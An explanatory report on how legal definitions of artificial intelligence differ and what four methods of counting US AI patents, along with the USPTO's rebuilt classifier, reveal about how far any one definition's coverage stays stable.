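# Can a legal definition of an AI system be fixed once? What the varying count of AI patents shows

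## What a legal definition of AI has to do

Readers use a law's definition of artificial intelligence (AI) to work out which systems the law regulates. These definitions differ a lot. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Weitzel (2025) reviewed a hundred entries from regulations, legislation, national strategies and international agreements, covering 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found no definition in 32 of them. Of the hundred, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning or adapting, and 36 describe AI as mimicking some human attribute.

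People who measure AI also need a definition, and theirs vary too. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, compared four methods for identifying AI patents, which put AI's share of all US patents in 2019 between 3 and 17 percent. An economist can report all four figures and explain the spread, but a legislature needs a definition that classifies a given piece of software one way, and preferably the same way next year, because whoever sells it either owes the duties in the statute or doesn't. It is not obvious that anyone can write a definition of AI once and have it keep doing this.

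### Who relies on a scope clause

A legal definition takes effect only through a scope clause, the provision that sets what and whom a law applies to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when. A scope clause might read "this Act applies to AI systems", and a separate definition then begins "'AI system' means". Schuett's argument depends on distinguishing the scope clause from the definition, because a legislature can always write a scope clause that doesn't use the term AI.

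A presentation to the AI task force of the Colorado General Assembly noted that definitions of AI are often broad and that other parts of the law limit what it covers, for instance by attaching duties only to systems with "significant effects". A very wide definition can be fairly harmless if these other provisions keep the law's scope narrow.

Different people need to know at different times whether a system legally counts as AI. A company has to decide first, while it is still designing the product and has no ruling to go on. A supervisory authority needs the answer before it can demand documents or impose a fine. Someone whom software has turned down for a job or a loan needs it to find out whether the law gives them any rights against the company. Courts usually decide last, and their answer binds the others.

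### Wording, reading and coverage

Legal philosophers' stock example of a dispute about scope comes from a 1957 lecture in which H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars. Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes, and concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning with a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

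The wording, reading and coverage of such a rule can change more or less independently. The wording is the text on the sign, "No vehicles in the park". The reading is how wardens and courts interpret that text, for example as "anything with wheels and a motor". The coverage is the set of actual objects that the rule keeps out. Suppose the sign goes up in 1958 and everyone accepts the motor reading. Sixty years later electric scooters arrive, and the coverage grows although the wording and the reading have not changed. Then a judge decides that "vehicle" means anything fast enough to hurt a pedestrian. This changes the reading and extends the coverage to racing bicycles, while the wording stays the same. If the council then repaints the sign as "No vehicles or racing bicycles", the wording changes but the coverage does not, because the judge's reading already excluded racing bicycles.

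"Fixed once" can mean that the definition's wording, its interpretation, or the set of things it covers stays the same.

It is easy to fix the wording of a legal definition, but that does not guarantee that courts will apply it the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses Garner v Burr, an English case of 1951 about a statute that made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court considered the same text and the same coop, and reversed the decision. It held that the coop was a vehicle for this statute, which was partly meant to protect road surfaces from the kind of damage iron wheels cause.

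A 2018 US Supreme Court case, Wisconsin Central v. United States, shows how the three senses differ. The Court had to decide whether a 1937 statute that taxes railway workers on "any form of money remuneration" covers stock options. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Gorsuch wrote for a majority of five that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, though new applications may arise as the world changes. The majority read "money" in this statute as a medium of exchange. Electronic pay transfers therefore count, though they were rare or unknown in 1937, and stock options don't, because people don't buy things with stock. On this account, the statute's coverage grew while its wording and reading stayed the same.

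The four dissenters read the same word differently. Justice Breyer pointed out that a worker can't hand a paycheck to a grocery cashier either, but has to deposit it first, much as a worker has to sell stock. After eighty years, the Court split five to four over a word as ordinary as "money". Some scholars doubt that readings can stay fixed at all. *The Meaning of Sex*, a law review article, examines the Supreme Court's decision that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. It argues that long-standing statutes are inherently dynamic.

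Weitzel reports that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, declines to give a single definition of AI in its recommendation on AI ethics, because any such definition would have to change over time as technology does. If the majority in the money case is right, the definition need not change, since a law's wording and interpretation can stay the same while new things come under them. But the majority had a test, "medium of exchange", that a person can apply to a payment method nobody had thought of in 1937. A definition of AI would need a similarly durable test.

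### Covering too much, covering too little

Even a definition that everybody reads the same way can cover the wrong things. It is over-inclusive if it covers things that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out things that the purpose does give reason to regulate. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), a reply to Hart, gives an example of both. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, evidently to stop people from settling in for the night. One man is waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and stretched out, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. As worded, the statute covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket.

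Legal definitions of AI can cover too much or too little. Schuett points out that "able to achieve goals in the world" covers game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. The same phrase leaves out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, yet a regulator would worry about that car most. Weitzel gives further examples of definitions that cover too much. Some include any "engineered" system, and a dictionary explains "engineered" as designed and built using scientific principles, which also describes a sundial. A quarter of the jurisdictions in Weitzel's survey use definitions that would include a sundial or a dollar-store calculator. Regulators wouldn't pursue a sundial maker, but they would be relying mostly on common sense rather than the definition, which doesn't help a company whose product is a less obvious case.

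A system is borderline if competent people classify it differently under the same definition. Commenting in February 2025 on EU guidance about the term "AI system", the law firm Linklaters said that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, surely uses AI and the old arcade game Frogger surely doesn't, but that there is no bright line between them. Sometimes people also disagree about where one system ends and the next begins. Weitzel imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers that can't work without consulting a weather app. If the two apps count as one "system", the makers of the weather app may owe the duties that come with hiring software, even if they have never heard of the hiring app. None of the laws and policies that Weitzel reviewed defines "system".

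Statisticians measure how well a rule sorts things by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items labelled AI that are AI by some chosen standard. Recall is the share of all the AI items, by that same standard, that the rule finds. Suppose a market has 1,000 software products, and a panel of experts judges 100 of them to be AI. We can test three definitions against the panel's judgement.

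| Definition | Products it labels AI | Of these, AI according to the panel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 48 | 96% | 48% |
| Middling | 120 | 80 | 67% | 80% |
| Broad | 400 | 98 | about 25% | 98% |

The broad definition misses only 2 of the panel's 100 products but raises 302 false alarms, while the narrow one misses 52 and raises 2 false alarms. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the percentages don't measure. With different experts on the panel, both columns of percentages could change even if the three definitions stayed the same.

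Low precision and over-inclusiveness are related but different faults. Precision is measured against whatever standard the person measuring picks, here the experts' opinion of what AI is, while over-inclusiveness is measured against the purpose of the law. A definition could match the experts on all 1,000 products and still be over-inclusive, because every expert would call a strong chess program AI but few laws have any reason to regulate it.

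### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett noticed that legal scholars kept judging AI definitions by criteria they never justified, so he wrote the criteria down and traced each to its legal origin in the EU and the United States. He then applied them to existing definitions by computer scientists (going back to 1969), legal scholars, and public bodies such as the OECD and the US Congress. The table gives his requirements and verdicts. It uses "exact wording" for what he calls "precision", because "precision" could be confused with the statistical measure.

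| Requirement | What it demands | Origin | Do AI definitions meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that the law's objective gives no reason to regulate | Proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that belong | Effectiveness | No |
| Exact wording | Let a reader determine clearly whether a case falls under the definition | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | No |
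| Understandability | Let people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicability | Let a reader decide with little effort, from information usually at hand | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice | Yes |

Some of these requirements come from legal principles, and a regulation that breaches those principles can be void. EU treaty law requires Union action to go no further than its objectives need, and the EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to tell what their obligations are. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1926 that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

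Schuett objects that many definitions of AI are not worded exactly enough. Many compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute, while others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no easier to define. AI can also be defined as a rational agent, one that takes the best available action, but no system always does, so the definition would have to specify how often it must. Schuett's example of an impractical definition is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a typed conversation. No court could run the test every time a party disputed whether a product was AI.

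Flexibility is the only requirement that is clearly met, and Schuett bases it only on good legislative practice. The computer scientist John McCarthy remarked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Schuett replies that this concerns what people loosely call AI and need not affect a specific definition. That is true of a definition with its own test, but the meaning of one that relies on the everyday sense of "intelligence" could well change as everyday usage changes, even if its wording stays the same.

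Schuett calls his verdicts "necessarily subjective", and he reached them by argument, without testing the definitions on a sample of real systems. Weitzel examined a larger collection and reached much the same conclusion, that most legal definitions of AI are inapplicable, vague or over-inclusive. There is also reason to expect such failures, because exact wording makes a definition less flexible. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, observed that definitions based on a comparison with humans adapt easily to new technology, while definitions based on specific capabilities offer the exactness that law needs but go out of date quickly. Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, and would rather have legislatures name particular techniques, uses and capabilities.

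### Do courts cope?

Schuett considers the obvious reply that many legal terms are vague and courts manage. The reply is a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats vague laws as an important part of every legal system. Traffic law has exact speed limits, but it also needs a rule against careless driving, because people can drive badly in more ways than measurable limits can cover. When drivers and police disagree about what counts as "careless", a court decides. Linklaters similarly says of the EU's term "AI system" that grey areas are common in law, and that copyright lawyers have long worked without a sharp line between an idea, which nobody can own, and its expression.

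Schuett answers first that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is among the vaguest terms. His second answer is that judges would face the same problem if the matter were left to them, since the rules they built up case by case would have to meet the same six requirements. He grants that lawyers from common-law countries, who are used to judge-made definitions, may see this differently. The second answer is weaker, because a court has all the facts about the one system in front of it and never has to settle every case at once.

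Relying on courts to settle a definition means that people may have to wait for a ruling to learn what it covers. Burr found out that his chicken coop was a vehicle only after he had towed it down the road, been prosecuted and won before the magistrates. A new AI statute also lacks the long run of earlier rulings that helps people interpret "careless driving". Weitzel reports that innovators and investors have begun to pass over the EU market, citing uncertainty about its AI law. This is weak evidence, because companies have every reason to complain about a law that binds them. Weitzel concedes this, but notes that some of the same companies ask for regulation elsewhere.

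The remaining claim is that "AI" is unusually vague. Schuett offers no measurement to show that people disagree more about AI than about vehicles or careless driving. The patent studies don't make that comparison either, but they do measure the AI side of it by applying several definitions of AI to the same set of documents and counting how many fit each one.

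## How four methods count AI patents

Patents are convenient for testing definitions of AI because there are millions of them, anyone can read them, and they all have the same parts: a title, an abstract, a description of how the invention works, and claims, which set out what the owner can stop others from doing. In a study published in its final form in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in December 2025, Hötte and colleagues used four different methods to pick out AI patents from those the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted from 1990 to 2019. They wanted to find out whether economists' conclusions about AI depend on the choice of method, rather than which method is best.

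Researchers have to devise such methods because patent offices don't keep a list of AI patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) points out that neither the US nor the Chinese office has an official class for AI. Instead, each patent has one or more codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which sorts inventions by technical field. Each code runs from general to specific. In G06N3/08, for example, G stands for physics, G06 for computing, and G06N for computing with particular kinds of model, while the full code stands for ways of training neural networks.

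AI inventions are scattered across this system. *The network advantage* (2026), a study of how scientific knowledge spreads between regions, searches for AI patents with a long list of CPC codes. The list covers neural networks and speech recognition, but also wind turbines, fuel cells, drilling and nuclear power plants. Anyone counting AI patents therefore has to decide what makes a drilling patent also an AI patent.

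### Searching for words

The simplest method is a word search. Hötte and colleagues searched the title, abstract, claims and description of every patent for about forty terms that the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern had published in 2018. The terms fall into three groups: symbolic systems (such as "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition"), learning (such as "machine learning" and "neural networks") and robotics (such as "computer vision" and "robot").

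This method treats as AI whatever inventors describe in the vocabulary of AI research. Some of the terms on its list are loose, such as "decision making", which people also do, and "robot", which also describes a factory arm that repeats one fixed movement. The list also includes "logic theorist", the name of a 1956 theorem-proving program, which is unlikely to appear in many recent patents. The team found that four terms (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) would have been enough to find most of the patents.

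A keyword search is easy to run and check, but whoever writes the list of terms has to know the field, because a missing term can leave out a whole branch. The list also goes out of date. In July 2025 the team asked several versions of ChatGPT, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral, for keywords that would find current AI patents. Machine learning still dominated the answers, but the chatbots added terms for particular applications and hardware.

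### Following citations

Another way to find AI patents is by the scientific papers they cite. Applicants and examiners cite papers for reasons such as explaining the technology or showing how the invention differs from what the public already knows. Hötte and colleagues count a patent as AI if it cites at least one paper in the field that Web of Science, a database of research papers, calls "Computer Science; Artificial Intelligence".

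The citations come from Reliance on Science, a database built with software that recognises references to papers in the text of patents. Each link between a patent and a paper has a confidence score, and the method uses only links that scored above three. At that level the links have a precision of 99.5 percent and a recall of 93 percent. A linked patent therefore almost certainly cites the paper, but that doesn't make it an AI patent in any other sense.

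This method defines AI as technology that grows out of academic AI research. It excludes any invention whose patent cites no papers, as was the case for about two thirds of the US patents granted in 2019. One citation is enough for a patent to be included, so a patent on a protein could count as AI because it cites a paper about an algorithm for comparing sequences. Such citations may be why drug makers account for 17 percent of the patents this method finds, compared with about 1 percent for each of the other methods. Among the patents it finds in the chemistry section of the CPC, the biotechnology company Genentech owns the most.

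### Combining codes and keywords

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, published a method in 2019 that a team of patent experts validated. The method covers AI techniques such as deep learning and logic, functions such as vision and language, and fields of use such as health and business. A patent counts if it has certain patent codes, certain keywords in its title, abstract or claims, or a specific combination of codes and keywords.

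Combinations help because many words in AI patents are also ordinary mathematical terms. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) lists keywords from the searches of WIPO and the UK's Intellectual Property Office. They include "deep learning" and "chatbot", but also more general terms such as "logistic regression", "clustering" and "objective function". A search can accept "deep learning" on its own but require a suitable computing code alongside "clustering".

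WIPO treats AI as a collection of techniques and functions that experts can list, and it includes hardware as well as software. The count depends on what the experts put on the list. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026), which follows WIPO's scheme, counts codes for augmented reality as AI, including one for head-up displays. The count also depends on how researchers search the patents. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used WIPO's codes and key phrases but looked for the phrases only in titles, and found 132,000 AI patents from 1976 to 2019. Hötte and colleagues, who also searched abstracts and claims, found 158,652 over a shorter period.

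### Training a classifier

The USPTO's own researchers used machine learning to find AI patents, in a dataset that Alexander Giczy, Nicholas Pairolero and Andrew Toole released in 2021. They divided AI into eight parts: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, and AI hardware. Hötte and colleagues describe how the office built the classifier:

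1. For each part of AI, the researchers chose a "seed" set of patents that several classification systems all placed in the relevant field. These serve as positive examples.
2. They then found all the patents with a connection to the seeds, through citations, shared CPC codes or membership of the same patent family (patents on one invention in several countries).
3. From the patents that remained, they drew a random "anti-seed" set, which serves as negative examples.
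4. They converted the abstracts and claims into numbers with Word2Vec, a technique that gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar contexts, and encoded each patent's citations as well.
5. They trained the model to tell seeds from anti-seeds, applied it to the other patents, and checked a small sample of its predictions by hand.

A patent counts as AI in this process if it resembles the examples closely enough. No one writes a definition of AI beyond naming its eight parts and choosing the seeds. Because the anti-seeds come from patents with no link to the seeds, the model learns mostly from clear cases on either side, but it must also classify unclear ones.

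The 2021 dataset covers 13.2 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2020, and a later version extends it to 2023. Hötte and colleagues used only the patents granted from 1990 to 2019. They regard the dataset's concept of AI as the broadest of the four because it includes many inventions that merely use AI for another purpose.

### How large the sets are

The four methods produce sets of very different sizes. Together they label about 732,000 distinct patents as AI, but a patent that counts under one method may not count under another.

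| Method | What makes a patent AI | Patents, 1990–2019 | Share of the 732,000 | Share of this set that all four methods find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | It uses terms from AI research | 54,145 | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Science | It cites an AI paper | 178,004 | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| WIPO | It has listed codes, keywords or both | 158,652 | 21.7% | 6.3% |
| USPTO | It resembles known AI patents | 595,047 | 81.3% | 1.7% |

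This report uses the figure of 54,145 keyword patents from the main table of the published paper. The paper's appendix still gives 67,187, the figure from a 2022 preprint by Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*.

Over the whole period, the USPTO set is eleven times as large as the keyword set. The gap is smaller for 2019 alone. Of the patents granted that year, the USPTO method labels 16.6 percent as AI, the highest of the four shares, and the lowest share is about 3 percent. In the 1990s, all four shares were only 1 or 2 percent.

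The range of 3 to 17 percent runs from the lowest to the highest of the four methods' separate shares. The abstract of the published paper is easy to misread because it says that between 3 and 17 percent of patents are classified as AI "by at least one of the approaches". That sounds like the share of patents that any of the four methods labels AI. But that combined set has only one share in a given year, and it can't be lower than the 16.6 percent that the USPTO method finds. Hötte and colleagues put this more clearly in their 2024 working paper, which describes approaches that account for "shares that range from 3-17%".

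### How much the sets overlap

Sets of different sizes don't necessarily mean that the methods use very different definitions of AI. A strict and a loose version of the same definition would also produce sets of different sizes, with the smaller set inside the larger one. To see whether this happened, we have to look at which patents the methods have in common.

The four methods have 10,062 patents in common, or 1.37 percent of the 732,000. This percentage overstates the disagreement, because the overlap can't be larger than the smallest set, the 54,145 keyword patents. Even if the other three sets included every keyword patent, the overlap would be only about 7.4 percent.

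A more informative measure is the share of keyword patents that are also in all the other sets, which is 10,062 out of 54,145, or about 18.6 percent. The keyword set is the smallest, so differences in size can't explain why the rest are missing from at least one of the larger sets.

Even the broadest method, the USPTO's, leaves out many patents that a narrower one classifies as AI. The USPTO set contains 595,047 patents, and the union of all four sets contains about 137,000 more.

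At least 68 percent of the patents that any of the four methods labels as AI have that label from only one method. The methods assign 985,848 labels to about 732,000 patents, which leaves roughly 254,000 extra labels after counting one per patent. The 10,062 patents that all four methods label as AI have three extra labels each, about 30,000 in total. The remaining 224,000 or so extra labels can belong to at most that many other patents, so no more than about 234,000 patents have two or more labels.

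To compare the methods in pairs, Hötte and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose two methods label 90 patents each and agree on 30 of them. Together they label 150 patents, so the similarity is 30/150, or 20 percent. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 20 percent therefore share a third of their members.

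The team calculated the similarity of each pair of methods for every year and found no value above about 20 percent. WIPO's method agrees most with the others, and the keyword method agrees least. Over the period, similarity rose noticeably between the WIPO and keyword sets and between the science and USPTO sets.

Again, the sizes matter. The highest possible Jaccard similarity of two sets is the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, which gives these limits for the period as a whole:

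| Pair | Highest possible similarity |
|---|---|
| Keyword and USPTO | 9% |
| WIPO and USPTO | 27% |
| Science and USPTO | 30% |
| Keyword and science | 30% |
| Keyword and WIPO | 34% |
| Science and WIPO | 89% |

The keyword and USPTO sets differ too much in size to be very similar by this measure, however well the two methods agree. But the science and WIPO sets are nearly the same size, so their similarity could have been as high as 89 percent. It is 20 percent at most, which means they share no more than about 56,000 patents, roughly a third of either set. The two methods give almost the same count of AI patents, but most of the patents they count are different.

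### Findings that change with the method

An economist's answers to some basic questions about AI would depend on which one of these sets they used. The figures below are from Hötte and colleagues. A patent can belong to more than one industry, and the data on public support end in 2017.

| | Keyword | Science | WIPO | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the 1990s | 98% | 669% | 238% | 387% |
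| Growth in the 2000s | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth in the 2010s | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Patents with public research support, 2010–17 | 33% | 52% | 28% | 22% |
| Patents from universities | 5% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Patents from machinery makers | 49% | 28% | 54% | 22% |
| Patents from drug makers | 1% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The methods differ most on recent growth. In the keyword and WIPO sets, AI invention took off in the 2010s, while in the science and USPTO sets it appears to have grown more slowly than in the 1990s. Hötte and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 preprint that this difference could matter for policy. The UK government had just published a national strategy in which it expected a great deal from future AI inventions, but by the USPTO's method, the growth of AI patenting had begun to slow in about 2010.

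The difference is less certain than the table suggests. The team found that most differences between the methods' yearly growth rates were not statistically significant, partly because a decade has only ten yearly values. A rise in keyword patents is also hard to interpret. The keyword list favours terms that became popular from the mid-2000s, so the count rises if people invent more AI, but also if they start to describe the same kinds of invention as "machine learning". The team concedes that its keyword results may reflect a short-term trend of this kind.

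The choice of method could also affect policy on public research funding. About half of the recent patents in the science set relied on publicly funded research, compared with a little over a fifth in the USPTO set. A minister defending a research budget would prefer the first figure. But that figure follows fairly directly from the method, because patents that cite academic papers are more likely to come from universities, and governments fund much of university research.

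Some of the differences between industries similarly result from how each method selects patents. Machinery makers account for about half of the keyword set, which is unsurprising because the search terms include "robot", "robots", "robotic" and "robotics". WIPO's method filters for the physics section of the CPC, which includes computing, so 95 percent of the patents in its set have a code from that section.

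### Findings that hold for all four

Other conclusions change little from set to set. IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the five companies with the most AI patents in every set, and IBM always comes first, with 5 to 9 percent of the patents that companies own. The lower ranks vary somewhat. Apple, for instance, is in the top ten only in the science set, which is also the only set where Samsung is not in the top ten.

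All four methods also show that no small group of companies owns most AI patents. The four largest owners hold between 12 and 18 percent of the company patents in each set. Hötte and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. It is 1 if one company owns everything and 1/n if n companies have equal shares. It ranges from 0.007 for the keyword set to 0.014 for the USPTO set, the values that about 140 and 70 companies with equal shares would produce. Concentration does not rise steadily in any of the sets over the thirty years.

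The paper's abstract nevertheless describes AI patents as "concentrated among a few firms". The numbers support the weaker claim that the same few companies lead in every set. They also cover only inventions, so a company could have a small share of the patents and still control most of the data, the computing power or the market for finished products.

The study's main economic question was whether AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and sets off further inventions in many fields, as electricity and the computer did. The team looked for three traits of such technologies: fast growth, use in many fields, and combination with other technologies. They concluded that all four sets of patents are consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology. The keyword set does best on growth and breadth of use, the WIPO set does best on combination, and the USPTO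 set is weakest on all three.

The evidence for growth is fairly strong. The four sets grew by an average of 12 to 15 percent a year, compared with 5 percent for all US patents.

The evidence on breadth of use is less clear. The team measured breadth partly with an index based on where later citations come from. If s is the share of citations from each section of the CPC, the index is 1 minus the sum of all the s², so it is 0 if every citation comes from one section and rises as citations spread out. The AI sets score between 0.73 and 0.81, below the 0.83 for US patents as a whole. The team considers the lower scores natural and also uses a second measure, the number of different technical classes that cite an average patent. All four AI sets score higher on this measure than patents in general.

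To measure how far AI patents combine with other technologies, the team counted how many technical classes an average patent belongs to. At the level of codes like G06N, the figure is between 1.9 and 2.1 for the keyword, science and WIPO sets and 1.6 for the USPTO set, compared with 1.8 for all US patents. By this measure, patents in the USPTO set, the largest of the four, combine fewer technologies than the average US patent.

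Hötte and colleagues suggest that the agreement on these broader findings is a sign of partial convergence on what AI is. But the methods may agree simply because they all draw heavily on computing patents, even if they classify different parts of computing as AI. At least two-thirds of the patents in each set have a code from the physics section, and computer makers are the largest industry in all of them. Four different samples of computing patents would probably also have IBM at the top. Computing patents as a whole grew by 13 percent a year, which is in the middle of the range for the AI sets.

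### Limits of the study

The study covers only patents granted in the United States, which gives too much weight to American inventors. They account for 62 to 75 percent of each set, and Chinese inventors for 1 or 2 percent. Patents are also an incomplete record of invention. Some industries patent far more than others, some inventions aren't suitable for patents, and a patent doesn't show whether anyone used the invention.

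The data end in 2019, before large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) came into wide use, so the study can't show whether the methods would agree more or less about recent patents. Hötte and colleagues expect the methods to have changed, and they found in an informal check that the classification authorities had recently revised many CPC codes related to those in WIPO's search. Wu, Min and colleagues are trying to keep up with such changes, and in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* they promise continuous updates to a newer dataset, AIPat.

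The range and overlap of the counts also depend on which four methods Hötte and colleagues compared, and on which versions they used. Cockburn and his co-authors, for example, had searched only patent titles for their keywords and had added two classes from an older US system, one for AI and one for robots. Hötte's team searched the full text and dropped the classes.

The study has no list of true AI patents to check the methods against, so it can't measure their precision or recall. The 10,062 patents that all four methods find are probably the safest examples of AI in the data, but a patent that only one method finds isn't necessarily a mistake. The team recommends using several methods and choosing them according to the question. It suggests keywords or WIPO's search for studying AI as a general-purpose technology, citations for its links to academic research, and the USPTO's classifier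 for its spread into other products.

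## Why one definition still gives different counts

The four methods disagree partly because each starts from a different idea of what AI is, but counts can differ even when the definition stays the same. The USPTO has built its dataset of AI patents twice. For the second version, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) kept the eight-part definition from the 2021 dataset but replaced the software and added to the examples it learns from, as they describe in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*. The new dataset labels about 50% more documents as AI than the old one did, and it also drops many that the old one included.

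### What the patent office changed

The definition briefly describes each of its eight parts. Machine learning, for instance, means computational methods that learn from data, while planning and control means systems that generate plans to reach specified goals. A patent document counts as AI if its abstract or claims describe the use of at least one of the eight, even if AI isn't the new part of the invention.

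Both datasets use eight separate models, one for each part. The 2021 models represent text with Word2Vec, which gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears. The 2023 update uses BERT for Patents, a language model whose numbers for a word depend on the words around it. The update also stopped using citations, because the old design could include only 50,000 of them and the patents in the training data cite more than 760,000 others.

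The 2021 models had learned mostly from clear cases. For the update, the team added three groups of examples:

- Graduate students in AI at Florida International University labelled 1,147 documents close to the boundary between AI and not-AI. A simple model picked the documents it was least certain about, and learned from every ten new labels before it picked more.
- Patent examiners had labelled 800 documents to test the 2021 models. The team reused those on which two examiners had agreed.
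- New searches found AI documents from 2019 to 2023. For most parts of AI, these added 10 percent to the existing positive examples.

The new examples are few, but the team gave each group of examples about the same total weight in training. Only 31 of the students' documents were positive examples of machine learning, so each counted as much as about 34 ordinary positive examples. Only 19 were positive examples of natural language processing. The students' decisions about a few difficult patents therefore strongly influenced models that later labeled 15.4 million documents.

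### How the labels moved

We can compare the two datasets on the documents from 1976 to 2020 that both cover. These documents include published applications as well as granted patents, so the numbers are larger than in the four-method comparison.

| Labelled AI by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | 1,183,214 | 45% |
| Only the 2021 dataset | 332,239 | 13% |
| Only the 2023 update | 1,113,051 | 42% |
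| At least one dataset | 2,628,504 | 100% |

The 2021 dataset labels 1,515,453 documents as AI, and the update labels 2,296,265, or 52 percent more. Of the documents labeled AI in either dataset, 45 percent are labeled AI in both (their Jaccard similarity). No two of the four methods had a similarity above about 20 percent in any year. A common definition may well help explain the higher overlap, but the two datasets also share much of their design and training data.

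The update leaves out 22 percent of the documents that the 2021 dataset included, so it isn't just a looser version, which would include all of them.

In the planning and control category, for example, the 2021 dataset has 931,992 documents and the update has 929,379, a difference of 0.3 percent. These similar totals hide a large change in which documents are counted. Only 506,725 documents are in the category in both datasets, while 847,921 are in it in one dataset but not the other.

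To find out which dataset was right more often, the team had reviewers read some of the disputed documents from 2019. On whether a document counted as AI at all, the reviewers agreed with the update on 19 of 30 documents and with the 2021 dataset on 11. The paper's headline figures for the update, a precision of 68 percent and a recall of 79 percent, rest on these 30 documents. For AI hardware, however, the older model was right on 20 of 30. The team also warns that the sample may make the update look better than it is, because most of the students' examples came from 2018, only a year earlier.

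The definition's wording stayed fixed, then, while its coverage changed by more than a million documents. Apart from the software itself, a count of AI patents can change for four reasons:

| Cause | What differs between two counts |
|---|---|
| Concept | What people mean by AI |
| Threshold | How high a score a document needs to get the AI label |
| Human judgement | How people apply the same definition to the same document |
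| Time | The patents, their vocabulary and their classification codes |

The rebuild held only the concept constant, so it can't show how much each of the other factors contributed, though there is some evidence on them individually.

The effect of the concept of AI on the count is hard to isolate because researchers who use a different concept usually use a different method too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose data Stanford's AI Index uses, works from a list of 35 categories and searches by code and keyword. Pairolero and colleagues point out that the center found just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020. The USPTO's 2021 models, at a threshold chosen to give a realistic total, label nearly 150,000 documents as AI from the United States alone. Some of that gap comes from the concept and some from the search method,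 but nobody has measured how much comes from each.

### What a threshold does

Each of the eight models covers one part of AI and gives every document a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the document belongs to that part. A document is labeled as AI if at least one of its scores reaches the prediction threshold. A patent that scores 0.55 for vision and 0.1 for everything else is therefore an AI patent at a threshold of 0.5, the default in both datasets, but not at 0.6. A higher threshold generally improves precision and reduces recall.

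Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) tried a range of thresholds on the first set of models in the methods supplement to *Inventing AI*, an earlier USPTO study. Between 50 and 80 percent, each five-point rise removed about 2,500 of the AI applications for 2018, or 4 percent of the original number. Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent would therefore remove about a quarter of them. The growth curve kept the same general shape, so the threshold affected the number of AI applications more than the growth trend.

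The best threshold depends on what the count is for. Someone who only wants an accurate total can use a simple relationship from Pairolero and colleagues:

N × recall = M × precision

N is the true number of AI documents, and M is the number that the model labels as AI. Precision times M and recall times N both equal the number of correct AI labels. If precision and recall are the same, M equals N, because the model wrongly includes as many documents as it misses.

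A total can therefore be right even if most of the AI labels are wrong. Toole and colleagues tested the first models on 368 documents, of which examiners judged 40 to be AI. The models labelled almost as many, 37, but only 15 of those were among the examiners' 40, a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent. This might satisfy an economist who wants a total, but it is not much use to somebody who wants to know about one particular patent. With only 37 AI labels to check, the true precision could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower.

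In this test, precision and recall were equal at a threshold of 35 percent. Pairolero and colleagues couldn't repeat the test for the update because they had used the same documents to train it. Instead, they looked for the threshold at which the update finds as many AI documents as the older models do at 35 percent. That threshold was 81 percent for documents from 2000 to 2014, but 90 percent for those from 2017 onwards. They suggest 86 percent as a compromise, or 93 percent to reproduce the older dataset's total at its usual threshold of 50 percent.

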